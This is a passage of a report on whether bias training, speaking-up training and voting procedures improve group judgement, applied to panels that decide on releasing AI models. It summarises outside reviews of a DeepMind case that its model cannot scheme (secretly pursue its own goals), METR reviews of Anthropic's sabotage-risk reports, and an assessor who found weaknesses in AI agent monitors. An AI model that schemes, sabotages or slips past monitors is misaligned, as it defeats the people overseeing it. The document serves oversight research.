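### Courses that aim at attitudes

In *Implicit-Bias Remedies*, Greenwald, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) reviewed attempts to weaken people's implicit biases, along with the group training that organisations offer. They found no established method that durably reduces implicit bias or reliably reduces discrimination. They recommend borrowing from public health, where officials often prevent harm without changing individuals. For example, an organisation could hide irrelevant personal details from evaluators, or search its records for unexplained gaps between groups and look for the cause.

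Many courses rely on the idea that people who learn about their biases will overcome them. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* treats this idea as one of the field's common mistakes. Researchers have often judged courses by the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair a social group with good or bad qualities. Scores on the test predict behaviour poorly, so a course can improve them without improving decisions. Axt and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Policy Implications of Implicit Social Cognition*, describe some of the field's recent findings as pessimistic.

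Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019), in *The mixed effects of online diversity training*, compared attitudes with behaviour in a large global organisation. They randomly assigned 3,016 employees to one of three online courses, each about an hour long. Two courses taught how stereotypes affect decisions at work, gave participants their Implicit Association Test results, and had them practise responses to workplace situations. The third, a comparison course, covered active listening and psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without being punished.

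At the end of the stereotype courses, employees expressed more support for women and more readily admitted that they were as biased as other people. The differences were fairly small, between about 0.15 and 0.22 of a standard deviation. Over the following months, the organisation sent seemingly unrelated emails inviting employees to suggest colleagues to mentor over coffee, to nominate someone for an award, and to spend 15 minutes on the phone with a new hire. Employees who had taken the stereotype courses were, overall, no more likely to choose women.

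The courses did change some groups' behaviour. American women who took them chose more women for the coffee meetings, mainly because they used the programme to approach senior colleagues themselves. Members of racial minorities in the United States nominated more minority colleagues for awards, but white employees' nominations did not change. Attitudes changed most among people who had been less supportive of women, while behaviour changed most among people who already supported them. Similarly, reviewers on a release panel might agree with a course on the value of dissent but still keep quiet at the next meeting, except for those who would have spoken up anyway.

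The participants were volunteers, about 27% of those the organisation invited, so the results may not hold for employees who would avoid such a course. The researchers also measured attitudes immediately after the training, when people may have given the answers they thought the organisation wanted.

### Training that changed decisions

The best evidence for training comes from programmes that dealt with a specific decision or gave people practice. The police programme in the review lasted about 12 hours. Officers learned in a classroom how bias affects judgement and how to calm a confrontation, then practised in a simulator that gave them immediate feedback. Afterwards they treated members of the public better, particularly poorer people, and complaints of discrimination fell over the next ten months. The programme needed trained instructors and special equipment, which would be expensive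 for a panel of five reviewers.

A much cheaper programme also had some success. *Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring* (Arslan, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at an engineering and telecommunications company of about 100,000 employees. The researchers randomly assigned managers to receive one of two videos or no video. Managers in the video groups were emailed a link to a seven-minute video when they were about to choose whom to interview. In the diversity version, two senior executives asked them to judge candidates on their skills, to consider which perspectives their team lacked, and to "try to bring someone into the team" from an underrepresented background. Watching was voluntary, so the researchers counted every manager assigned to the video, whether or not they watched it. Counting only those who watched could have inflated the result, since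 keen managers may have been more likely to watch.

The next table shows how the diversity video changed the chance that a vacancy had at least one such person on its shortlist, or that the manager hired one.

| Applicants | On the shortlist | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +3.0 points | No significant change |
| Foreign nationals | +2.7 points | +2.1 points |
| Women who were foreign nationals | +2.1 points | +1.2 points |

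The results for women come from 10,433 vacancies and were part of the analysis the researchers registered in advance. They also hoped to study race and ethnicity, but the company could supply only nationality, so they added the other two rows later. Those rows are based on fewer vacancies, 7,759 for foreign nationals. The researchers left out more than 40% of the original vacancies, mostly because they did not know the nationality of the person hired. If the video changed how often managers hired people whose nationality was missing from the records, the estimate could be too high or too low.

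The changes are small in absolute terms but larger relative to outcomes without the video. The chance of hiring a foreign national rose by about a fifth, from roughly 10% to 12%. Arslan and colleagues also found no sign that the effect faded when managers filled later vacancies, even though they did not receive the video again.

The second video featured the same executives and praised teams with varied perspectives, but never mentioned diversity or inclusion. Managers who received it did not differ significantly from managers who received no video or, for most outcomes, from those who received the diversity video. The experiment therefore can't show how much the explicit appeal mattered.

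A third study, run over several years at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested a longer workshop. Researchers offered departments in science, engineering and medicine a 2.5-hour session based on the idea that bias is a habit. Participants took a version of the Implicit Association Test beforehand, then learned about six common forms of gender bias and discussed example cases. They also learned five techniques for countering bias, such as judging people by their individual qualities, and wrote down what they would do differently.

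Devine, Forscher and colleagues (2017), in *A gender bias habit-breaking intervention led to increased hiring of female faculty*, grouped the departments into 92 units, paired similar units, and randomly chose one of each pair for the workshop. They then compared hiring in the two years before the workshops with the two years after.

| Departments | Women among new hires, before | Women among new hires, after |
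|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 32% of 85 | 47% of 101 |
| No workshop | 33% of 109 | 32% of 113 |

The workshop departments hired about 15 more women than they would have at their old rate. The difference between the two groups' changes just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the estimate is compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one. The overall share of women on the faculty did not change, which is unsurprising after only two years. The researchers included nearly every eligible department at the university, so a larger sample would have required departments from other universities.

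### Less bias, or a clear instruction?

Neither hiring study shows that anyone became a better judge of candidates. Managers might hire more foreign applicants because they stopped undervaluing them, or because they learned that senior executives wanted more foreign hires, without judging applicants any differently. Arslan and colleagues acknowledge that managers may have changed the weight they gave to different criteria or complied with a leader's request. The video's effect was also much stronger in the country where the company has its headquarters, and the chance of hiring a woman from abroad more than doubled there. Managers there may be closer to the executives in the video, but the video also worked better in other wealthy countries with relative equality between men and women.

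The Wisconsin results are open to similar doubts. Devine and colleagues note that one would expect a balanced intake if equal numbers of qualified men and women had applied, but their staff records don't show who applied. Participants may have overcome their biases, argued harder for women on hiring committees, or made their departments more attractive to the women who received offers. An earlier survey supports the last explanation, as it found that faculty in the workshop departments felt that they fit in better and that their colleagues valued them more.

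To tell whether training made managers less biased or just more obedient, researchers could send trained and untrained managers the same application under different names, as Quinn did with the pupils' writing. They could also check how well the new employees did their jobs. Neither hiring study did so.

For a company that wants a more varied workforce, it may not matter which explanation is correct. It matters more on a release panel, because nobody knows in advance which verdict is right. If a chief executive recorded a video asking reviewers to be tougher, they might raise more objections, but these could be weak. Reviewers who object to please the chief executive may also approve a model when the chief executive seems to be in a hurry. It is safer for the video to ask for specific steps than for a particular outcome. For example, it could ask reviewers to check which tools the testers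 had switched off, and leave the conclusion to them.

### Training in reasoning

Some training deals with errors of reasoning instead of attitudes towards groups. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested computer games and instructional videos about six such errors, including anchoring and confirmation bias, the two that the 2025 review left out. Players made judgements during a story, learned which biases they had shown, and practised avoiding them.

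The games reduced bias by at least 32% on tests taken immediately afterwards and by at least 24% on tests taken two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% at both points. These effects lasted much longer than those of implicit bias courses usually do. However, the tests measured the same errors that the participants had studied, so people may have recognised the kind of question without reasoning better elsewhere.

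In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether training against confirmation bias carries over to decisions outside the training. They gave 290 graduate students a single training session, which the course timetable placed before a business case for some students and after it for others. Nobody told the students that the case was related to the training. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after booster rocket seals failed in cold weather. Before that launch, engineers had compared the temperatures of earlier flights with damaged seals but left out the flights without damage, which would have made the link with cold much clearer.

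Trained students were less likely to choose the poor solution that fitted their first hypothesis. Of the training studies, this one is closest to a release decision, because a reviewer who reads only the successful attacks on a model, or only the failed ones, can make the same mistake. Students were trained in an order set by the timetable, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. The field setting was a classroom, and the case had a known answer. Training may have less effect on an experienced reviewer with a strong opinion about a particular model than on a student with no stake in the case.

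Training reviewers to reason better would help with some of the problems that arise in groups. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt found that people who have read all the information still judge new facts in light of the preference they already have. Training against confirmation bias might weaken that tendency, but it would do less for a reviewer who reasons well and finds a flaw but decides not to mention it.

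### Training people to speak up

Chang and colleagues' experiment included a course on psychological safety, which was about speaking up, but the researchers used it only as a comparison for the courses on stereotypes. Every group received some training, so the results can't show whether the course helped.

Airlines have the longest experience with this kind of training. They developed crew resource management after accidents in which crew members had failed to challenge a captain's mistake. It teaches crews to communicate and to question one another. In *Does Crew Resource Management Training Work?*, Salas, Wilson and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of the training and found that trainees generally liked it, but that the evidence on learning and behaviour was mixed and its effect on safety remained unclear. Serious accidents are rare, so any effect on safety would be hard to detect.

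In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016), Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues randomly assigned about 70 practising anaesthetists to take a short workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation, in which actors playing colleagues did things that called for a challenge. Those who had already taken the workshop did not speak up significantly more than the others. Asked what had held them back, the anaesthetists mentioned uncertainty about the problem and respect for the other person's experience, among other things. A reviewer who defers to a more experienced colleague is in much the same position, and a workshop does not make that reviewer any more certain about the problem.

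Mock-jury studies offer some evidence on group discussion. In two that Merla and colleagues reviewed, jurors were given instructions or an orientation video about implicit bias. They talked more about bias while deliberating, but the gaps between their verdicts did not shrink, though the verdicts showed little bias to begin with. The warnings sometimes led jurors to mistake justified scepticism for prejudice. On a release panel, a reviewer with a sound technical objection to an outside assessor's experiment might similarly be accused of favouring colleagues.

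A panel can make speaking up easier without any training, by using the private first judgements and simultaneous votes discussed earlier. Training may be more useful for teaching reviewers how to use such procedures. Teachers in Quinn's experiment received no instruction in the rubric, and Education Next cites earlier research suggesting that rubrics don't make grades more consistent unless teachers learn how to apply them. A release panel could practise on the file of a model the company has already released. Each reviewer would score it alone, and the panel would then compare the scores and rewrite any criterion that people had understood differently. This would take an afternoon and give reviewers the practice and feedback that the police programme and the reasoning games both provided.

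## How far do these findings apply to a handful of reviewers judging an AI model?

In April 2026, an outside team of six published a review of a Google DeepMind safety case. The review is the closest published example of a small panel judging an AI model while taking deliberate steps to limit conformity.

DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). It claimed that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (a grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested) to do such harm. DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

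*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who each worked about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They first studied how to write and check safety cases. Each member then read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts before the group discussed it. Over the next six weeks, members took separate parts of the work. For instance, two members each checked the logic of one half of the argument and then criticised the other's results. The whole team also tried to show that the model was unsafe, to offset the bias of authors who want their own case to succeed.

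The team found gaps in the case's scope and evidence. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it themselves as over $1 billion in losses, over 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees, or whether the company had used the case to decide on release. They also found disasters that required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. The reviewers considered the test results moderate evidence that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use.

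Many of their recommendations are about the order of work. Reviewers should work out for themselves how the model could do harm and which parts of the case are weakest before reading the developer's answers. Developers should state what decision the case supports and describe the system and its users. If some evidence has to stay secret, they should say that it exists and let trusted reviewers see it.

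Barrett and colleagues believe that assessing individually before discussing made their thinking more varied. Their notes offer some support for this. Taken together, the solo notes already contained many of the concerns the group later developed. When the group reread them at the end, they also found a few significant points that nobody had followed up, such as the possibility that a model can scheme partly or unreliably. A panel can only make this check if it keeps its members' first notes.

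But there was no comparison group that discussed the paper from the start, and the six might have found the same problems that way. They had also all studied the same method, which Bloomfield helped to devise, just before reading the paper. Some of their objections concern departures from that method's rules, and six people with the same preparation are likely to notice the same departures. The right answer is also unknown, because nobody can check whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused severe harm.

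### How other outside reviews worked

METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's own reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's autonomous actions contribute to a later catastrophe. The second review, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, took three weeks, compared with three months of part-time work on the DeepMind case. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), a small team received the unredacted report on 11 February, asked more than two dozen follow-up questions, and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. The team received a revised report on 3 March and submitted its updated review the next day.

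METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A panel that meets before release won't have that kind of evidence.

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), also used interviews with key employees and a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm. An earlier draft listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems between the two, but a reader of the final version alone can't tell which objections Anthropic answered and which the reviewers came to see as less serious. In 2026 METR published its reviews of both versions of the report, with a list of what it had removed.

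Anthropic's internal stress-testing team reviewed the same 2025 report, and *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* links to both reviews. Both were favourable, but METR had seen a draft of the internal review, so they are not fully independent opinions. The company also said in its announcement that some disagreements with the reviewers remained, and that it preferred to publish rather than wait for consensus. That is a sensible precedent, because a panel that must agree before reporting has a reason to play down its disagreements.

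The 2026 review also contains the closest thing to an observation of conformity in an AI safety judgement. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Three first said this was likely and two said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 thought the model could do this. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on the five, but could not say how much without a fuller description of it.

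The five may have misread the question. To find out, Anthropic could have followed up with the other eleven too, since a neutral check should sometimes move people in the opposite direction. It could also have reported both sets of answers, because a chief executive might react quite differently to five of 16 (31%) than to none.

Some assessments involve even fewer people. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Working alone removes the pressure to agree with other reviewers, but leaves nobody to catch the assessor's mistakes.

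### How AI panels differ from FDA committees

The best evidence on voting comes from the FDA, whose committees work under quite different conditions.

| | FDA advisory committee | AI review panel |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Usually 6 to 18 voters | Often a handful; OpenAI's board committee had four members in September 2024 |
| Who appoints members | The regulator | Usually the developer |
| Time allowed | About a day of meeting, with files beforehand | Three weeks to three months for the outside reviews above; companies rarely publish times for internal ones |
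| Power | Advice | Mostly advice, though a Google council had to approve some safety cases |
| Commercial pressure | Mainly on the applicant | On the panel's own employer or client |
| Public record | Transcript and named votes | A summary, if anything |
| Secrecy | Largely open meetings | Confidentiality agreements and redactions |
| Known outcomes | Drug withdrawals and new warnings over many years | Some incidents and broken safeguards, often on models that newer ones soon replace |

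A unanimous vote should impress a chief executive less when it comes from a panel of five members than from a panel of twelve. If members judge independently and are each right 70% of the time, all five will be right 17% of the time, but all twelve will be right only 1.4% of the time. Newham and Midjord's slides on the FDA votes show accuracy rising with committee size, but by less with each extra member.

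It is harder to say how the appointment of members and the secrecy of meetings would change the results. In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Markou and Chan point out that FDA committee members are outsiders who do not report to the agency. Members of a permanent internal committee have bosses and careers to consider, so dissent may be riskier for them, and a rule that protects it would then be more useful. But they might also vote strategically, for example by supporting a colleague's project in return for later support, which a simultaneous vote would not prevent. Markou and Chan also note that speaking up may be less risky in a closed meeting than before an audience, which would make the voting rule matter less. They expect status and conformity to play some part in both settings.

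Employees of a developer may also assume from the start that the model will be released. Newham and Midjord simulated votes in which everyone begins 80% confident that the answer is yes. Committees were unanimous 43% of the time when members voted in turn and 29% when they voted simultaneously. The share of herd votes was 8.4%, almost the same as in evenly balanced cases. Based on this simulation, simultaneous voting would still help a panel that leans towards approval, but under either rule its votes would be unanimous more often than those of a panel with no initial leaning.

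The FDA explains in its guidance on voting that secret ballots are generally unsuitable, because the public should be able to connect each opinion with the expert who holds it. An AI panel can have members vote simultaneously and record their names afterwards, as the FDA does. Because it has no public audience, it could also keep the names from members' own managers, which would give members some protection that the FDA's experts don't have and may not need.

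Evidence from online communities suggests that the voting results are not unique to the FDA. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026) examined communities whose members vote publicly and in turn. Later voters tended to defer to the earlier discussion instead of reporting their own scrutiny, especially if they were on the edge of the community's network. Outside members of a company panel are in a similar position. Yet the communities' choices seemed sound, judging by the outcomes the researchers could observe. Simultaneous voting may therefore do more to show how much scrutiny went into a verdict than to change the verdict.

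### Why a company can't learn this from its own panel

A company could try to settle the matter by holding votes in turn for some years, then switching to simultaneous votes and comparing. The FDA's result gives an idea of the effect to look for. After Markou and Chan's adjustments, the share of unanimous votes fell from 44.5% to 32.1%. The usual formula for the number of votes needed under each rule is:

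n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is 7.84 × (0.247 + 0.218) / 0.0154, or about 237 votes under each rule. A panel that makes ten decisions a year would need about 24 years of voting in turn and another 24 of voting simultaneously.

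Detecting even a fall as large as the FDA's raw one, from 45% to 26% of votes being unanimous, would take about 96 votes under each rule, or nearly ten years for each. Errors are rarer than unanimous votes, so they would take longer to study. To detect a fall as large as the one in drug withdrawals, from 8.6% to 3.4%, a company would need more than 300 released models under each rule. Long before then, the company would have changed its panel, tests and models many times, and any of those changes could explain the difference.

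Companies could pool their records. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a precedent for cooperation, a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But if four companies each made ten decisions a year and chose the voting rule at random every time, they would need about 12 years to collect 474 panel votes. Pooling would therefore work better with measures that yield more data from each decision, such as how often members move towards the majority between their first private judgement and their final vote. A panel of seven would then produce seven observations per decision instead of one.

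Experiments with past cases could be much faster. Researchers could build files from the evidence available before each model's release, including some models whose safeguards later failed badly and others whose safeguards held. Dozens of panels could then review the same files within a few months, each using a randomly assigned procedure. The files would have to disguise the models, because reviewers who recognised one would remember what happened to it. They would also have to include enough models whose safeguards held, or reviewers would soon learn to object to everything. These panels would have less at stake than real ones, but they could include the same kinds of people, and researchers could check their verdicts against what happened.

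A third option is to give the same live file to two panels that use different procedures, so that differences between files don't affect the comparison. Suppose that on 17.4% of files only the panel voting in turn was unanimous, and on 5% only the panel voting at once was. The overall shares would then match the FDA's, and about 112 files would be enough. That is still too many for one company, but using two panels can be useful even on a single file.

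Comparing two panels' lists of concerns gives an estimate of how many both panels missed. If one panel lists 12 concerns and the other lists ten, with six on both lists, the second panel has found half of the first panel's concerns. If it found half of all the concerns, there are about 20 in total. The panels have listed 16 between them, so about four remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate is too low if the panels tend to miss the same concerns, so the company should choose people with different backgrounds for each.

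### Which remedies are likely to transfer

Private first judgements are among the safest practices to adopt. They keep members from hearing the majority too early, which should matter whether the subject is a reef, a job candidate or an AI model. The DeepMind review showed that a small team can make such judgements on a long technical document. Simultaneous voting is likely to transfer for much the same reason. The FDA has tried it with experts making important decisions, and it takes a panel almost no effort.

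Exchanging findings before preferences and keeping a shared list of findings should also transfer, because release files are long and specialists read different parts of them, which is how hidden profiles arise. Merla and colleagues found good support in studies of hiring and grading for setting criteria in advance, and reviewers can shift their standards for an AI test as easily as for a job applicant.

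Organised dissent is less certain to work on such a panel, because employees may discount a colleague whom the chair has told to object. The DeepMind team avoided this problem by asking everyone to attack the case. It also wrote three full counter-arguments, including one against relying on human oversight. A panel could do the same, but reviewers who all look for danger may exaggerate it, and nobody has measured by how much.

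The benefit of a more varied membership is uncertain for a different reason. Variety has a tiny average effect in ordinary teams, but one missing specialist can be decisive for a particular file. The benefit therefore depends on whether the company can tell in advance which specialist is missing. In the DeepMind review, members with more experience of AI, AI evaluation and safety assurance found problems more readily at the first reading, so choosing members for variety over experience could make a panel worse.

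It is uncertain whether training against confirmation bias would help such a panel, because the best evidence comes from students with no stake in the case. It is also uncertain whether AI reviewers would help, because their resistance to pressure varies widely between models. Giving more weight to members with a good record is promising only for a panel that regularly makes forecasts it can soon check.

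Courses on implicit bias are unlikely to help. They have little lasting effect even on judgements about race and gender, and a release panel is more likely to be biased towards an employer or a familiar way of reasoning than by race or gender. Anonymous objections are also unlikely to work, because so small a group can rarely keep them anonymous. Recruiting for demographic variety alone probably won't improve verdicts, though a company may have other good reasons to do it.

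### A panel of seven, from file to verdict

Suppose a developer wants to release a model to the public but worries that it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Three of its seven panel members work for the developer: the chair, a machine learning engineer and a security engineer. The outside majority consists of a virologist, a statistician, a fraud investigator and a railway safety engineer. Another outsider facilitates but does not vote.

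Before anyone opens the file, the members agree to consider whether to release the model as planned and whether to release it with restrictions. They also agree on what would count as an adequate test. Each member then spends two days reading alone. According to the summary, a filter stopped 198 of 200 attempts to get dangerous help. Each member sends the facilitator a private estimate of the risk and a list of doubts, however small. All seven lean towards releasing the model as planned.

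Three of the doubts turn out to matter. The security engineer notes that users will be able to upload photographs as soon as the model launches, but the filter reads only text. The virologist says that amateurs who get stuck would want to show someone a picture of their work. Neither is alarmed, because the engineer doesn't know what people would photograph and the virologist doesn't know how the filter works. The statistician points out that only eight testers made the 200 attempts, 25 each. If attempts by the same tester have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 attempts contain about as much information as 200 / (1 + 24 × 0.5), or roughly 15, independent ones.

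The facilitator circulates all the doubts as written but leaves out the estimates. When the members read the first two doubts together, they realise that a photograph might get past the filter. They ask the developer's engineers to test this. The test takes three days, and the filter misses 11 of 20 photographs.

At the meeting, the member with the highest private estimate of the risk speaks first and the chair last, and everyone can see a list of the findings for and against release. The members all vote at the same time by pressing buttons, and see no results until they have voted on both questions, since the first result might influence their second vote. They vote six to one against the planned release and five to two for a release without photographs. The statistician and the investigator, who voted against the release without photographs, write a short opinion on the eight testers,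 which goes to the chief executive and the board's safety committee with the recommendation.

| Step | Guards against | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on questions and criteria | Standards that shift to suit a preference | 1 hour each | Good for hiring and grading, none for AI panels |
| Read alone, then write an estimate and doubts | Conformity and herding | 17 hours each | Fairly good from forecasting and experiments; one AI review without a comparison |
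| Circulate doubts without estimates | Unshared information, early preferences | 4 hours for the facilitator, 1 hour each | Good from student experiments |
| Discuss from a shared list, chair last | Unshared information, deference | 3 hours each | Some for the list, indirect for the chair |
| Vote on both questions at once | Herding | Half an hour each | Good on unanimity, weaker on accuracy |
| Send a minority opinion with the verdict | Dissent that never reaches the decision-maker | 4 hours in all | Almost none |

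The times are guesses, but they show where the effort goes. They add up to about 166 hours, or 21 working days in total for eight people, and reading takes 14 of those days. Any serious panel would have to read the file and meet, and the other steps take about 33 hours, or roughly four working days. The extra test adds three days to the schedule, but without it the panel would have approved the model unanimously.

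The example is favourable because the panel's members happened to know the two facts that mattered and wrote them down. If the developer had left the security engineer off the panel and the file had not mentioned photographs, seven careful outsiders could have followed every step and still approved the release.

### Delay, scarce outsiders, secrecy and overruling

Companies release models quickly, and Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will want fast reviews. DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for immediate successor models for only about four months, so a three-month review would use up most of that period. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a team could work much faster. But part of the delay was avoidable, because the reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing things DeepMind had not published, such as a description of the system and a list of ways it could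 cause harm. In closer contact with the company, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing parts. A company can also choose and train its panel and agree on most of the criteria while the model is still in training.

Finding enough outsiders is harder. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the people able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. Even METR receives computing credits from companies it works with. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, and 98% considered outside audits before release technically feasible. But the question did not cover staffing, and only 8% of the respondents worked in industry.

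A panel of seven needs only a few people who can evaluate a frontier model, though, along with others who understand viruses, statistics or how safety systems fail. Some of the DeepMind reviewers had never worked on a safety case and learned the method from background reading at the start of the project. Companies could also share a pool of trained outsiders, but then one person's blind spot would affect several companies' models. Rotating the members would reduce that problem but not remove it.

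Companies also have secrets that rivals want, but METR's reviews suggest this is manageable. Anthropic let METR read the full 2026 report, kept five passages out of the public version, and asked for one change to METR's review. METR said the change did not affect its main conclusions. Charnock and colleagues list further protections, including supervising outsiders' work, limiting what they can take off site, and requiring a waiting period before they can join a competitor. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors already inspect sensitive sites.

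Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment, and here the reply is weaker. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's 2026 review but did not use it. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Until then, outsiders can't know whether any company has blocked an unfavourable review.

Leadership can also ignore the panel, however well it works, just as the FDA can ignore its advisory committees. *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) recounts how the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021, although no member of its advisory committee had voted in favour. But the votes and transcript were public, and the protest from medical and legal experts was unprecedented in the agency's history. A chief executive who overrules an internal panel faces no similar protest, because hardly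 anyone will know.

A company that doesn't publish everything could still make its panel harder to overrule. It could send the votes and any minority opinion to the board and the chief executive at the same time, and require written reasons from an executive who rejects the panel's advice. Charnock and colleagues propose something similar for embedded assessments. A named senior employee would answer for the company's response, serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and the company would publish which recommendations it had accepted. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Anthropic's earlier policy promised a roughly annual outside check on whether the company had followed its own procedures. Such a check could compare the dissent on file for a sample of panel decisions with what the board received.
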